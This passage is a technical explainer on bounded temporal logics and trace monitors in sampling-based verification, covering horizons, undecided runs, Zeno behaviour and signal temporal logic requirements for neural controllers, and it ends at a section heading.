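# Bounded temporal logics and trace monitors in sampling-based verification

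## What can be decided from one finite run

Sampling-based verification estimates how often a system meets a requirement. An engineer runs the system many times, usually in simulation, checks each run against the requirement, and infers a probability from the share of runs that pass. Engineers use this method for systems with random parts, such as a network that loses messages, and for systems with learned parts, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle.

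The best-known version is statistical model checking. Younes and Simmons (2006), in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, based it on simulation and hypothesis testing because computing the probability numerically scales poorly with model size. Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2010), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, wrote that numerical methods can handle at most about 10⁷ to 10⁸ states. Real control systems easily exceed that, and many have infinitely many states.

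### The sampling loop

A run, or trace, is one finite execution of the system, recorded as a sequence of time-stamped states. Statistical model checking repeats four steps.

1. Draw a run. The simulator picks every random quantity (sensor noise, the moment of a fault, the starting position) from its stated distribution, independently of earlier runs.
2. Check the run. A program called a monitor reads it and decides whether it meets the requirement.
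3. Record 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.
4. Infer the probability from the ones and zeros, with a confidence interval or with a sequential test that stops sampling once the evidence is strong enough.

Zuliani and colleagues ran this loop on a simulated fuel controller for a petrol engine. The controller copes with one failed sensor but shuts the engine down when two or more fail together. Three sensors failed at random, and each fault lasted one second. The requirement was that the fuel flow should at no point in the first 100 seconds stay at zero for a whole second. When the three sensors failed every 3, 7 and 8 seconds on average, the estimated probability of meeting the requirement was about 0.36, based on 606 runs. When each sensor failed every 30 seconds on average, the estimate was about 0.98, based on 43 runs. The statistics used only the count of passing runs, and the same loop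 would work on any system that can produce runs.

Step 1 of the loop requires every choice in the system to have a probability. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, warn that the method fails on models that leave some choices open, because there is no way to tell which distribution the simulation is sampling from. The tool PRISM makes such choices uniformly at random and displays a warning, according to its manual page *Statistical Model Checking*. The result then applies to a system that makes those choices uniformly at random, which may not be the system the user meant to test.

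Step 2 has a stricter condition, which is that the monitor must return a definite yes or no on every run. This is because the statistics in step 4 treat each run as the toss of a biased coin, where the bias p is the probability that a random run meets the requirement. Legay and Delahaye state that the result of each experiment must arrive in finite time, which in general restricts the method to requirements that a finite execution can decide. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) likewise assumes a simulator whose runs are "long enough" to evaluate the requirement, but for some requirements no finite length is enough.

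### Linear temporal logic on infinite runs

Identifying those requirements takes an exact language for stating them. The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 and which describes infinite runs s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Infinite runs suit systems with no planned end, such as servers and control loops. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes a terminating program's run infinite by repeating the final state forever.

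The smallest formulas are atoms, which are statements about a single state, such as "the distance is at least 3 m". Formulas combine with "not", "and", "or" and "implies" (→), and three temporal operators relate them to the rest of the run:

- G p ("always p") holds if p is true now and at every later position.
- F p ("eventually p") holds if p is true now or at some later position.
- p U q ("p until q") holds if q is true now or at some later position, and p is true at every position before that one.

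Position i of a run satisfies p U q when there is some k ≥ i such that q holds at k and p holds at every position l with i ≤ l < k. F p abbreviates "true U p", and G p abbreviates "not F not p". LTL also has an operator X for "at the next position". Operators can be nested. For example, G(r → F a) means that at every position where a request r occurs, an answer a occurs then or later.

Each of these formulas is either true or false on an infinite run, but a monitor can only check a finite prefix of one.

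### Good and bad prefixes

Suppose a robot must always be safe, written G safe, and it drives for an hour without touching anything. The record does not confirm the requirement, because the robot may hit a wall after the recording ends. If it had hit a wall in minute 12, the record would refute the requirement, whatever happened afterwards. A finite run can confirm but not refute the requirement that the robot eventually stops, written F stop. One moment of standing still confirms it, but an hour of driving does not refute it, because the robot may still stop later.

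A finite run is a *bad prefix* for a requirement if every infinite continuation of the run violates the requirement, and a *good prefix* if every infinite continuation satisfies it. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines a *safety property* as a requirement for which every violating infinite run has a bad prefix. "Always safe" is a safety property, and its bad prefixes are the finite runs that contain at least one unsafe state. A *co-safety property* is a requirement for which every satisfying infinite run has a good prefix, such as "eventually stops".

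Alpern and Schneider started from an older intuition that a safety property rules out some "bad thing" while a liveness property promises some "good thing". The bad thing must be irremediable and must happen at an identifiable point in the run. They defined a liveness property as one that every finite run can be continued to satisfy, so a liveness property has no bad prefixes. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so whenever a finite run refutes a requirement, it does so by violating the safety part.

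The "until" operator combines both parts. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, monitor C++ programs for the rule that no thread starts until initialisation has finished. The program violates the rule if a thread starts first and satisfies it if initialisation finishes first, whatever happens afterwards. The verdict stays open while neither event has occurred. If neither ever occurs, the run violates the rule, because "until" requires initialisation to finish, but the verdict stays open forever because no finite part of the run proves the violation.

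No finite run can confirm or refute one of the most ordinary requirements, that every request is eventually answered, G(r → F a). Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, use it as their example of a formula with no good prefix and no bad prefix. If a request is still waiting when the run ends, the answer may come later, so the run does not refute the requirement. If every request so far has been answered, a later one may never be, so the run does not confirm it either. Recording for longer does not help, because the same argument applies to the longer run.

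Logicians have redefined the temporal operators for finite runs in more than one way to force a yes or no. The 2008 report reviews a semantics due to Manna and Pnueli in which "eventually" must come true before the record ends, so a request still waiting at the end counts as a violation. It also reviews a "weak" semantics, due to Eisner and others, in which the same waiting request is not a violation. The two give different verdicts on the same record, and in each the verdict depends on when recording stopped. Bauer and colleagues conclude that any two-valued verdict on a finite run must be premature in such cases, and they use three verdicts: satisfied on a good prefix, violated on a bad prefix, and inconclusive (here, "undecided") otherwise. This is right for a monitor watching one live system, but it is a problem for the sampling loop because step 3 has no symbol for "undecided".

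### A robot and two runs

A time limit removes the difficulty. Consider an invented example. A neural controller, that is, a neural network that chooses the control inputs of a physical or simulated system, steers a robot near an obstacle, and a sensor samples the distance d to the obstacle once a second. The requirement is: during the first 4 s, whenever d is below 2 m, it reaches at least 3 m within 2 s. In symbols, with the time intervals attached to the operators,

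G[0,4](d<2 → F[0,2] d≥3).

This has the same structure as the request and its answer, with coming within 2 m as the request and moving back out to 3 m as the answer. Here are two runs, with distances in metres.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Run B | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

Run A satisfies the requirement. The robot is closer than 2 m at 2 s and at 3 s. Because it is too close at 2 s, it must reach a distance of 3 m by 4 s, and at 4 s the distance is 3.2 m. The sample at 4 s also meets the requirement that applies from 3 s.

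Run B violates the requirement. After the dip at 2 s, the robot again has until 4 s, but by then it has only reached 2.5 m. It reaches 3.5 m at 5 s, one second too late. That is soon enough for the dip at 3 s, but the requirement covers every dip, so missing one deadline violates it.

The first five samples are enough to decide both runs, forming a good prefix in A and a bad prefix in B. If a robot came too close at 4 s, the monitor would not reach a verdict until 6 s. No run takes longer than that to decide, because the two nested time bounds add up to 6 s. Without the intervals, the formula would be G(d<2 → F d≥3), and both runs would remain undecided.

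Neither the bounded formula nor the unbounded one implies the other. The bounded formula is stricter about how fast the robot must back away, but it does not cover a robot that comes too close at 5 s and stays there. The bounds determine what counts as a failure, so the choice should be justified by the application.

### Why undecided runs distort the estimate

Discarding undecided runs can distort the estimated violation rate, whether the requirement itself leaves some runs open or the runs were cut short to save computing time. Suppose an engineer simulates 1,000 runs of the robot but stops each at 4 s instead of 6 s. The monitor returns "satisfied" in 780 runs and "violated" in 20. In the remaining 200, the robot has come within 2 m and has not yet got back out to 3 m, but still has time left. If the simulation had continued, suppose the robot would have backed away in time in 140 of those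 200 runs and failed to do so in the other 60. The full runs would then contain 20 + 60 = 80 violations.

| Treatment of the 200 undecided runs | Estimated violation probability |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 20/800 = 2.5% |
| Count them as satisfied | 20/1,000 = 2% |
| Count them as violated | 220/1,000 = 22% |
| Continue them to 6 s | 80/1,000 = 8% |

Dropping the undecided runs understates the violation probability by a factor of more than three, because they are not a random sample of the 1,000. A run is undecided because the robot is in trouble when the recording stops, and in this example 30% of such runs end in a violation, compared with 2.5% of the others. Counting the undecided runs as passes understates the probability slightly more. Counting them all as violations is cautious, but it gives nearly three times the true probability.

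More sampling does not remove this bias. With a million runs cut at 4 s, the engineer who drops the undecided ones would get an estimate very close to 2.5%, with a narrow confidence interval that excludes the true value. Without further assumptions, the truncated runs show only that between 2% and 22% of the sample violates the requirement.

Dropping undecided runs biases the pass rate most when the requirement is unbounded. A finite run can satisfy "eventually stops" but can never violate it, so the pass rate is 100% for any controller that stops in at least one run. For "always safe", the only decided runs are violations, so a single crash makes the pass rate 0%.

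PRISM's manual explains that 10 steps are always enough to decide whether a run reaches the state "end" within 10 steps, but whether it ever reaches "end" may remain undecided however long the run is. By default, PRISM stops each run at 10,000 steps and reports an error if the property is still undecided on any run.

When the model is known in detail, a simulator can instead stop with a 1 when the run reaches its target and with a 0 when the target has become unreachable. For this to work, a run must do one or the other with probability 1, as *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) states. Recognising that a target is unreachable requires knowledge of the model's structure. Budde and colleagues note that detecting it by sampling requires some such information, such as a lower bound on the transition probabilities, and a store of visited states that can grow as large as the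 model.

A neural controller coupled to a physics simulator rarely comes with any of this, so the requirement itself has to include a time limit. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping reinforcement-learning agents within safety rules, uses such a limit in its sampling argument. It draws paths of a fixed length H and records 1 if the agent reaches an unsafe state within H steps and 0 otherwise. Every path therefore gets a value, and checking a path takes time proportional to H.

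## Bounded linear temporal logic and how long each run must last

Bounded linear temporal logic (BLTL) is linear temporal logic with a finite time limit on every temporal operator. Zuliani and colleagues used BLTL to write their fuel-control requirement. They also proved that the time limits in a formula determine how long a run must last before a monitor can decide whether the run satisfies the formula.

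### Syntax and semantics

In their version, an atom compares one system variable with a constant: y ≥ v, y ≤ v or y = v. Larger formulas take one of four forms: ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∧ ψ ("and"), φ ∨ ψ ("or") or φ U[0,t] ψ, where t is a non-negative rational number. Everything else is shorthand. F and G are defined as before, with the time limit added, so F[0,t] φ stands for true U[0,t] φ and G[0,t] φ stands for ¬F[0,t] ¬φ. The implication φ → ψ stands for ¬φ ∨ ψ, and d < 2 stands for ¬(d ≥ 2).

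A run is a sequence of pairs (s₀,t₀), (s₁,t₁) and so on, where sᵢ is a state and tᵢ is the time the system spends in it before moving to the next. The time stamp of sᵢ is the sum of the earlier durations. A jump, such as a controller switching modes, takes no time, so two successive states can have the same time stamp.

An atom holds at position k if the comparison is true in state sₖ, and "not", "and" and "or" have their usual meaning. The formula φ U[0,t] ψ holds at position k if there is a number of steps i ≥ 0 that meets three conditions:

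1. The time that passes between positions k and k+i is at most t, that is, tₖ + … + tₖ₊ᵢ₋₁ ≤ t.
2. ψ holds at position k+i.
3. φ holds at every position k+j with 0 ≤ j < i.

Apart from the first condition, this is the "until" of ordinary linear temporal logic. At 2 s in the two robot runs, the formula (d≥1) U[0,2] (d≥3) holds in Run A and fails in Run B. In Run A the distances from that moment are 1.5, 1.2 and 3.2 m, so i = 2 satisfies the conditions. Exactly 2 s have passed, which the limit allows, and the robot has stayed at least 1 m away until then. In Run B the distance first reaches 3 m after three steps, or 3 s, which is over the limit.

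### Computing the horizon

The horizon of a formula is a length of run that is always sufficient to decide it. Zuliani and colleagues call it the sampling bound and compute it from the inside of the formula outwards. Writing h(φ) for the horizon of φ, the rules are:

| Formula | Horizon |
|---|---|
| atom | 0 |
| ¬φ | h(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ | the larger of h(φ) and h(ψ) |
| φ U[0,t] ψ | t plus the larger of h(φ) and h(ψ) |

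It follows that F[0,t] φ and G[0,t] φ both have the horizon t + h(φ). The time limits of nested operators add up, while a conjunction or disjunction of two formulas has the larger of their horizons.

For the robot requirement G[0,4](d<2 → F[0,2] d≥3), both atoms have horizon 0, so F[0,2] d≥3 has horizon 2 + 0 = 2 s. The implication is equivalent to an "or", so its horizon is the larger of 0 and 2 s, which is 2 s. The outer "always" adds 4 s, for a total of 6 s. With one sample a second starting at 0 s, a run needs seven samples. At 100 samples a second, it needs 601.

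The rules give a sufficient length, which is sometimes longer than necessary. The formula (F[0,5] p) U[0,4] q has horizon 9 s. For it to be true, however, q must hold by 4 s, and F[0,5] p has to hold only at samples before q does. With one sample a second, the last of these can be at 3 s, so 8 s of recording is enough. In many runs the verdict is also certain long before the horizon, so a monitor can stop early.

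### Why the horizon is long enough

The lemma behind these rules is about two infinite runs that have the same states and durations from position k onwards for as long as the time since k is at most h(φ). Either both runs satisfy φ at k or neither does, even if they differ later. The proof is by induction on the structure of φ.

- *Atoms.* The horizon is 0, so the two runs share at least the state at position k. An atom depends on nothing else.
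- *Negation.* ¬φ has the same horizon as φ. If the runs agree on φ, they agree on ¬φ.
- *"And" and "or".* The runs match up to the larger of the two horizons, and therefore up to each of them. They agree on both parts and so on the whole.
- *"Until".* Suppose the first run satisfies φ U[0,t] ψ because ψ comes true after i steps. At most t has passed by then. The runs match for t plus the larger of h(φ) and h(ψ), so from each of the positions k to k+i they still match for at least as long as φ and ψ need. By the induction hypothesis, φ and ψ have the same truth values at those positions in the second run. The durations are the same too, so the same i works there. Swapping the two runs proves the other direction.

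A monitor can therefore stop reading a run at the horizon. Every run of that length is either a good prefix or a bad prefix, so the sampling loop always gets a 1 or 0. In the 2013 journal version, Zuliani and colleagues credit the definition of the bound to Maler and Nickovic, who had conjectured a similar result for true-or-false signals of finite length.

The journal version lets the simulation stop once the duration *exceeds* the horizon, which matters for systems that make instantaneous jumps. If the horizon is 6 s and a run switches mode at exactly 6 s, the state after the switch also has the time stamp 6 s, and the formula may depend on it.

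### When time does not advance

The lemma limits the time a run takes but not the number of steps. Zuliani and colleagues therefore assume that the total duration t₀ + t₁ + t₂ + … grows without bound, so that no run makes infinitely many steps in a finite time. A run that breaks this assumption is called a Zeno run.

A standard example is a model of a bouncing ball in which each bounce takes half as long as the one before (½ s, ¼ s, ⅛ s and so on). A simulator that goes from bounce to bounce never reaches 1 s. Suppose the requirement is that the ball stays at or above the floor for 2 s. The infinite run satisfies it, because the ball is at or above the floor in every state, but the monitor never returns a verdict because the simulator never reaches 2 s. The same happens if a controller switches back and forth between two modes without any time passing. In both cases the formula has a truth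 value, but the program that should compute it does not terminate.

Discarding runs that exceed a step limit removes those in which time advances too slowly, which Zuliani and colleagues warn may bias the result. As with undecided runs in general, the bias can arise because a controller may switch rapidly when it is in difficulty. A simulator with a fixed time step avoids the problem as long as it doesn't allow an unlimited chain of instantaneous jumps. Each step then advances time by the same positive amount, so the number of steps is the horizon divided by the step length.

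### The fuel controller

In BLTL, the fuel-flow requirement from the earlier example reads

¬F[0,100] G[0,1] (FuelFlowRate = 0).

The inner "always" has a horizon of 1 s, the "eventually" adds 100 s, and the negation adds nothing. Each run therefore needs 101 s of simulated time.

Zuliani and colleagues estimated the probability that a run meets this requirement at four fault rates. They also tested whether the probability was at least 0.9 and whether it was at least 0.99, with at most a 0.001 chance of a wrong answer. The estimates below have a target interval of ±0.01, narrower than the one used for the figures quoted earlier. For the tests, they initially assumed that all values of the probability were equally likely.

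| Mean time between faults in the three sensors (s) | Estimated probability | At least 0.9? | At least 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | 0.356 | no (8 runs) | no (2 runs) |
| 10, 8, 9 | 0.853 | no (710 runs) | no (8 runs) |
| 20, 10, 20 | 0.984 | yes (44 runs) | no (1,626 runs) |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.996 | yes (44 runs) | yes (239 runs) |

A test needs few runs when the true probability is far from the threshold and many when it is close, such as a probability of 0.984 against a threshold of 0.99. One violating run does not decide the result, because the test concerns how often violations occur.

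The estimate in the last row is (x+1)/(n+2), where x is the number of passing runs out of n. With 227 runs it was 0.9956, or 228/229, so all 227 runs had passed. The coarser estimate of 0.98 for the same fault rate is 44/45, from 43 runs that had also all passed. The rise from 0.98 to 0.996 reflects the larger sample and is not evidence about the engine.

The longest test, with 1,626 runs, took 3,995 s on a desktop computer. The statistical calculation took only about 1 s, and the rest was mostly simulation, at roughly 2.5 s per run. If simulation time grows in proportion to simulated time, changing the 100 in the formula to 1,000 would make each run take about ten times as long.

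### Stopping too early, and counting in the wrong unit

A common mistake is to set the run length using only the time bound of the outermost operator. For the robot, this gives 4 s, which is why 200 runs in the earlier example were undecided. For the fuel controller, it gives 100 s. If the fuel flow drops to zero at 99.5 s and is still zero at 100 s, the recording does not show whether it would have stayed at zero for a full second.

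Using the largest time bound in the formula can also make the run too short. The formula F[0,10] G[0,5](d<2 → F[0,2] d≥3) requires the robot to reach, within 10 s, a 5 s stretch in which it backs away within 2 s whenever it gets close. The formula's horizon is 10 + 5 + 2 = 17 s, but its largest time bound is only 10 s. Adding up all the time bounds can make the run longer than necessary, but this only wastes computing time. For example, G[0,4] p ∧ F[0,5] q has a horizon of 5 s, and a 9 s run gives the same verdict as a 5 s run.

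The unit of the bounds matters as much as their sum. Plasma Lab, a statistical model checker from the French research institute Inria, accepts bounds in either time units or steps, according to Inria's *Bounded Linear Temporal Logic*. In its input language, "F <= 4" means within 4 units of time and "F <= #4" means within 4 steps. The two are equivalent if the model does not represent time.

For a robot with one sample a second, 6 steps last 6 s. If someone doubles the sampling rate, 6 steps last only 3 s, so a requirement written in steps changes meaning even though its text stays the same. In Simulink, the simulation program used for the fuel controller, the numerical solver determines how long each continuous step lasts, so the same step limit could cover different durations in different runs. Step limits have the advantage of guaranteeing that checking ends even if time stops advancing.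 They suit systems whose steps are meaningful units, such as rounds of a protocol or moves in a game.

### Metric and mission-time temporal logic

BLTL is a part of metric temporal logic, which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990. In that logic, a temporal operator can carry any interval of real numbers, including one that starts later than 0 or never ends. For example, F[3,4] p requires p to be true at some point between 3 and 4 time units from now. An upper limit b on such an interval counts toward the horizon in the same way as t does above.

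Time limits also help with exhaustive verification, which tries to prove that every run meets a requirement. Ouaknine and Worrell explain in *Towards a Theory of Time-Bounded Verification* that no algorithm can do this for metric temporal logic in general. It becomes possible when the total time has a fixed limit, though it still takes a lot of computation. Sampling avoids this difficulty because a monitor only has to evaluate the formula on one run at a time.

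Mission-time linear temporal logic (MLTL) is a related logic designed for aircraft, spacecraft and robots. Li, Vardi and Rozier (2022), in *Satisfiability checking for Mission-time LTL (MLTL)*, describe its intervals as whole numbers of generic time units, which a project can later define as clock ticks or seconds. An operator without an interval applies for the whole mission, which for a drone might be its half-hour battery life.

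MLTL and metric temporal logic treat "until" differently when its interval has a delayed start. In metric temporal logic, p U[3,5] q requires p to hold from now until q comes true, whereas in MLTL p has to hold only from time 3. A user who wants the stricter meaning in MLTL has to add G[0,2] p.

MLTL also gives a yes or no on every finite run, even one shorter than the horizon. "Eventually" fails if its condition isn't met before the run ends, and "always" holds if its condition isn't violated before then. A run of five safe states thus satisfies G[0,10] safe, although the formula covers eleven. The definition doesn't make a short run an error, so whoever sets up the sampling has to compare the length of the runs with the horizon.

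Li and colleagues also recommend checking, before any monitoring starts, that some run satisfies each requirement, that some run violates it, and that one run can satisfy all the requirements together. A requirement that no run can violate would pass on every sampled run, which would look like excellent performance. The check is hard in the worst case, being NEXPTIME-complete for MLTL in general and PSPACE-complete if every interval starts at 0, as all intervals in BLTL do. To run it, they translated the formulas into input for existing solvers.

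### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

Linear temporal logic on finite traces, often written LTLf, also gives a verdict for every recording. It keeps the unbounded operators but applies them only to the recording, so "always" means "until the recording ends" and "eventually" means "before the recording ends".

If the recording of Run B continues to 7 s and the robot comes within 1.8 m again at that time, the unbounded formula G(d<2 → F d≥3) requires the distance to reach at least 3 m at some later time.

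| Recording ends at | Last distance (m) | G(d<2 → F d≥3) on the finite trace | G[0,4](d<2 → F[0,2] d≥3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 2.5 | violated | violated |
| 6 s | 4 | satisfied | violated |
| 7 s | 1.8 | violated | violated |

At 4 s the robot has not yet backed away to 3 m, so the finite-trace formula fails. By 6 s it has done so, and the formula holds. At 7 s the robot approaches again and the formula fails, though another second could reverse the verdict. The verdict on the bounded formula stays the same throughout.

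Some formulas change their meaning more drastically. On an infinite run, G F p means that p is true infinitely often. On a finite trace it means only that p is true in the last state, because "eventually p" must hold there too and no later states remain. A requirement that a robot keep returning to its charger becomes a requirement that it be at the charger when the trace ends. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) gives a similar example, in which each reviewer reaches a moment after which all their submissions are eventually evaluated. On a finite trace this is equivalent to having every submission evaluated at the last instant, which acts as a deadline.

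Such a reading is correct when a run has a natural end. The same paper names automated planning and business processes as typical uses, since a plan has a last action and an order is eventually closed. A parking manoeuvre also has a natural end, when the car is parked. But if the engineer chooses how long to record, that length becomes an unwritten part of the requirement, and two teams that record for different times will estimate different probabilities from the same formula.

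A run with a natural end may also finish before the horizon of a bounded formula. Zuliani and colleagues treat a terminated run as infinitely long by repeating its last state, and a monitor can extend a run to the horizon in the same way. This is valid if the system stays in that state. If the simulator reached its time limit while the robot was 2.9 m from the obstacle and moving away, repeating the last state would wrongly show the robot stopping at 2.9 m, and the monitor could report a violation that would not have occurred had the simulation continued.

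### What a bounded pass leaves open

When a run satisfies a bounded formula, we learn nothing about what happens after the bound. This limitation matters more the longer the system will be in use. Suppose a robot's controller has a 0.1% chance of a collision in each minute, independently of earlier minutes. The chance of a collision is then about 1% over 10 minutes and about 45% over 10 hours. Ten-minute tests could measure the first figure accurately, but calculating the second from it requires assuming that the risk per minute stays constant. Wear, a draining battery or a slowly growing error in the robot's estimate of its position would break that assumption.

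For simple formulas, the direction of the error is known. The probability of G[0,t] safe can only fall as t grows, so it can overestimate the probability of staying safe forever but not underestimate it. The probability of F[0,t] stop can only rise, so it never exceeds the probability of eventually stopping. For nested formulas such as the robot requirement, the error has no fixed direction, because a longer outer limit makes the requirement harder to meet and a longer inner limit makes it easier.

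### Choosing the limits

Upper limits on run length usually come from how the system is used. Ouaknine and Worrell point out that flight-control software normally restarts at regular intervals, presumably after each flight, and that a run of a communication protocol normally has a time limit known in advance. They argue that most problems with hard deadlines exist only within a limited time span, but accept that some systems need unbounded analysis. If a whole mission is too long to simulate, short runs can start from states that occur late in it. This works only if the engineer knows how often those states occur, because otherwise the probabilities will be based on the wrong mix of starting states.

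Inner time limits should depend on how quickly harm can follow. Between 1 s and 2 s in Run A, the robot approaches the obstacle at 1.5 m/s and ends up 1.5 m away. At that speed it would hit the obstacle one second later, so allowing 2 s for backing away does not rule out a collision. Even a run in which the robot touches the obstacle and is 3 m away two seconds later would satisfy the formula. Adding G[0,6] d≥0.5 excludes such runs without requiring a longer simulation, because the horizon of the combined formula is still 6 s.

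If the right limit is uncertain, an engineer can evaluate several on the same runs, provided the runs are long enough for the largest. In Inria's tool, a user can replace the limit with a variable that has a range of values, which generates a set of formulas that some of the tool's algorithms check together. If the estimated probability is still changing at the largest limit, a longer one would give a different answer. If it has levelled off, that is some evidence that the limit no longer matters, though the estimates would not reveal a rare failure late in the mission. Choosing a limit because it gives the best result defeats the purpose of the comparison, which is to find the right limit for the system.

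### Sampling without a time limit

Some questions have no sensible time limit, such as whether a protocol ever reaches a deadlock. Several methods use sampling to estimate the probability of an unbounded "until", p U q. A run counts as 1 if q comes true and as 0 if p fails first. Each method needs extra knowledge or an assumption to end the runs in which neither happens.

Koushik Sen, Mahesh Viswanathan and Gul Agha proposed an early method that checks whether the probability of ever satisfying p U q is zero. A run can stop with a 0 when it reaches a state where this probability is zero. Sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small positive one, so the check needs information that sampling cannot provide. *A bounded statistical approach for model checking of unbounded until properties* (2010) identifies two drawbacks: the user must supply a parameter and is unlikely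 to get it right, and the method is valid only for models without loops, which excludes almost any controller that runs repeatedly.

Younes, Clarke and Zuliani offer two alternatives in *Statistical verification of probabilistic properties with unbounded until*. The first analyses the model before sampling to find every state from which q cannot be reached. It requires the full map of possible transitions, and they recommend it mainly for large Markov chains, which are models where the next state depends only on the current one. The second doesn't need this map. It ends each run with a small fixed probability at every step and gives more weight to the runs that still reach q. If the chance of ending is 1% per step, a run lasts 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so a run that reaches q after 100 steps counts as 1/0.37, or about 2.7. The weights make the average correct, but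 a few late successes can have very large weights, which makes the error hard to control unless the user knows roughly how long the system takes to reach q.

Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2017), in *Faster statistical model checking for unbounded temporal properties*, watch each run for signs that it has entered a bottom strongly connected component, which is a set of states that it can never leave and within which it can reach every state from every other. Once a run is in such a set, its long-term behaviour is known, and the method covers all of linear temporal logic. The signs are repeated visits to the same states. Suppose that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%. If a state had an exit that the run had not yet taken, the chance of missing it on all of 459 visits would be less than 1%. This reasoning needs a lower bound on the transition probabilities and states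 that recur, but a physics simulator with real-valued positions and speeds hardly ever returns to exactly the same state.

A fourth approach, *Unbounded-2-bounded*, uses time limits again, but the algorithm finds them. It first determines a number of steps that suits the system and the property, then estimates the probability of the bounded "until" with that limit. Both phases use only bounded formulas, so ordinary simulation is enough to check them.

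## Writing requirements for neural controllers in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for requirements on physical quantities that change over time, such as the position of a robot or the pressure in a tank. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced it in 2004. Maler recalls in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* that analogue and mixed-signal circuits originally motivated the work. STL has since become popular in robotics, including for robots with neural controllers.

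### Atoms and intervals

A signal has a value at every moment of a run. An STL atom has the form f(x) ≥ c, where x is the state of the system, f is a function that turns the state into a real number, and c is a threshold. In the grammar that Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, present, formulas combine atoms with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and each temporal operator carries an interval [a,b]. Their grammar lets b be infinite, but sampling needs a finite b. At time t:

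- f(x) ≥ c holds if the value of f at time t is at least c.
- G[a,b] φ holds if φ holds at every moment from t+a to t+b.
- F[a,b] φ holds if φ holds at some moment from t+a to t+b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ holds if ψ holds at some moment t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ holds from t until t′.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at time 0. The horizon rule for BLTL also applies here, with each temporal operator adding its upper limit b to the horizon.

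The robot requirement G[0,4](d<2 → F[0,2] d≥3) is already an STL formula. Unlike the BLTL of Zuliani and colleagues, STL allows atoms that use computed quantities, such as the distance |Pos − Ref| between an object and its target, and intervals that start later than 0, for example to skip a start-up phase. STL also refers to every moment in continuous time, although a simulator records only samples. Maler sees some benefit in avoiding a fixed time step but considers it more important that users can do arithmetic with times instead of counting ticks.

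### Recurring patterns

Most STL requirements are built from a few patterns. Several examples below come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify systems with both continuous and discrete behaviour. In its falsification category, tools search for inputs that make a simulated system violate a requirement. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists the formulas.

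| Pattern | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within limits | G[0,20] v<120 | A car's speed stays below 120 for the first 20 s. |
| Reach within a deadline | F[0,10] paceCount≥8 | A pacemaker's count of paces reaches 8 within 10 s. |
| Respond to a trigger | G[0,4](d<2 → F[0,2] d≥3) | Whenever the robot is too close in the first 4 s, it backs away within 2 s. |
| Settle after a change | F[0,2] G[0,1] e<0.065 | Within 2 s, the error e falls below 0.065 and stays there for 1 s. |
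| Recover repeatedly | G[0,70] F[0,30] y₅−y₄≥15 | At every moment in the first 70 s, the gap between two cars reaches at least 15 within the next 30 s. |

A trigger can be a state or a change of state. The atom d<2 is true as long as the robot is too close. To detect a shift into first gear, the competition uses ¬g₁ ∧ F[0.001,0.1] g₁, which means that the car is not in first gear now but will be within a tenth of a second. The car must then stay in first gear for 2.5 s.

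The settling pattern needs a target that is a constant or a recorded signal. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the target is neither. Within 10 time units of a switch turning on, a signal must enter a band of ±0.5 around some value that is not fixed in advance, and then stay in the band for 8 time units. STL cannot express "there is a value r such that". Signal first-order logic can, but its formulas are harder to monitor while the system runs.

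### The levitating magnet

One of the competition's neural networks controls the position of a levitating magnet. The input is a reference position Ref between 1 and 3, which can jump during the run, and the output is the actual position Pos. The requirement, called NN, is

G[1,37](|Pos−Ref| > α+β|Ref| → F[0,2] G[0,1] ¬(α+β|Ref| ≤ |Pos−Ref|)),

with α = 0.005 and β = 0.03.

The tolerance, α+β|Ref|, grows with the reference. At a reference of 2 it is 0.005 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.065, and over the allowed range it runs from 0.035 to 0.095. The part after the arrow is the settling pattern, because "not (tolerance ≤ error)" means that the error is smaller than the tolerance. The whole formula means that whenever the error exceeds the tolerance between 1 s and 37 s, a full second within tolerance must begin no more than 2 s later. The horizon is 37 + 2 + 1 = 40 s, which is the simulated time that the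 competition prescribes. A more lenient version in the competition uses β = 0.04, which raises the tolerance at a reference of 2 to 0.085.

Suppose the reference jumps to 2 at 10 s. The magnet comes within 0.065 of it at 11.4 s, drifts out at 12.1 s, and stays within that distance from 12.6 s onward. This run violates the requirement. The jump sets off the trigger, so a full second within tolerance must begin by 12 s. The first period within tolerance lasted only 0.7 s, and the second began after the 12 s deadline.

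Khandait and colleagues say the controller's purpose is to make the position stabilise after the reference changes. The formula is broader than this because any large error triggers the requirement, whether or not the reference has changed. It is also weaker, because the magnet only has to stay within tolerance for one second at a time. A magnet that repeatedly spends 1.9 s outside the tolerance and then 1.1 s inside satisfies the formula, although it is out of tolerance nearly two thirds of the time. If the formula required a longer stay, the reference could jump again before the stay ended, because in the less restricted version of the benchmark it may jump every 3 s, and settling and staying already take up 2 s and 1 s of that.

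### The steam condenser and NNx

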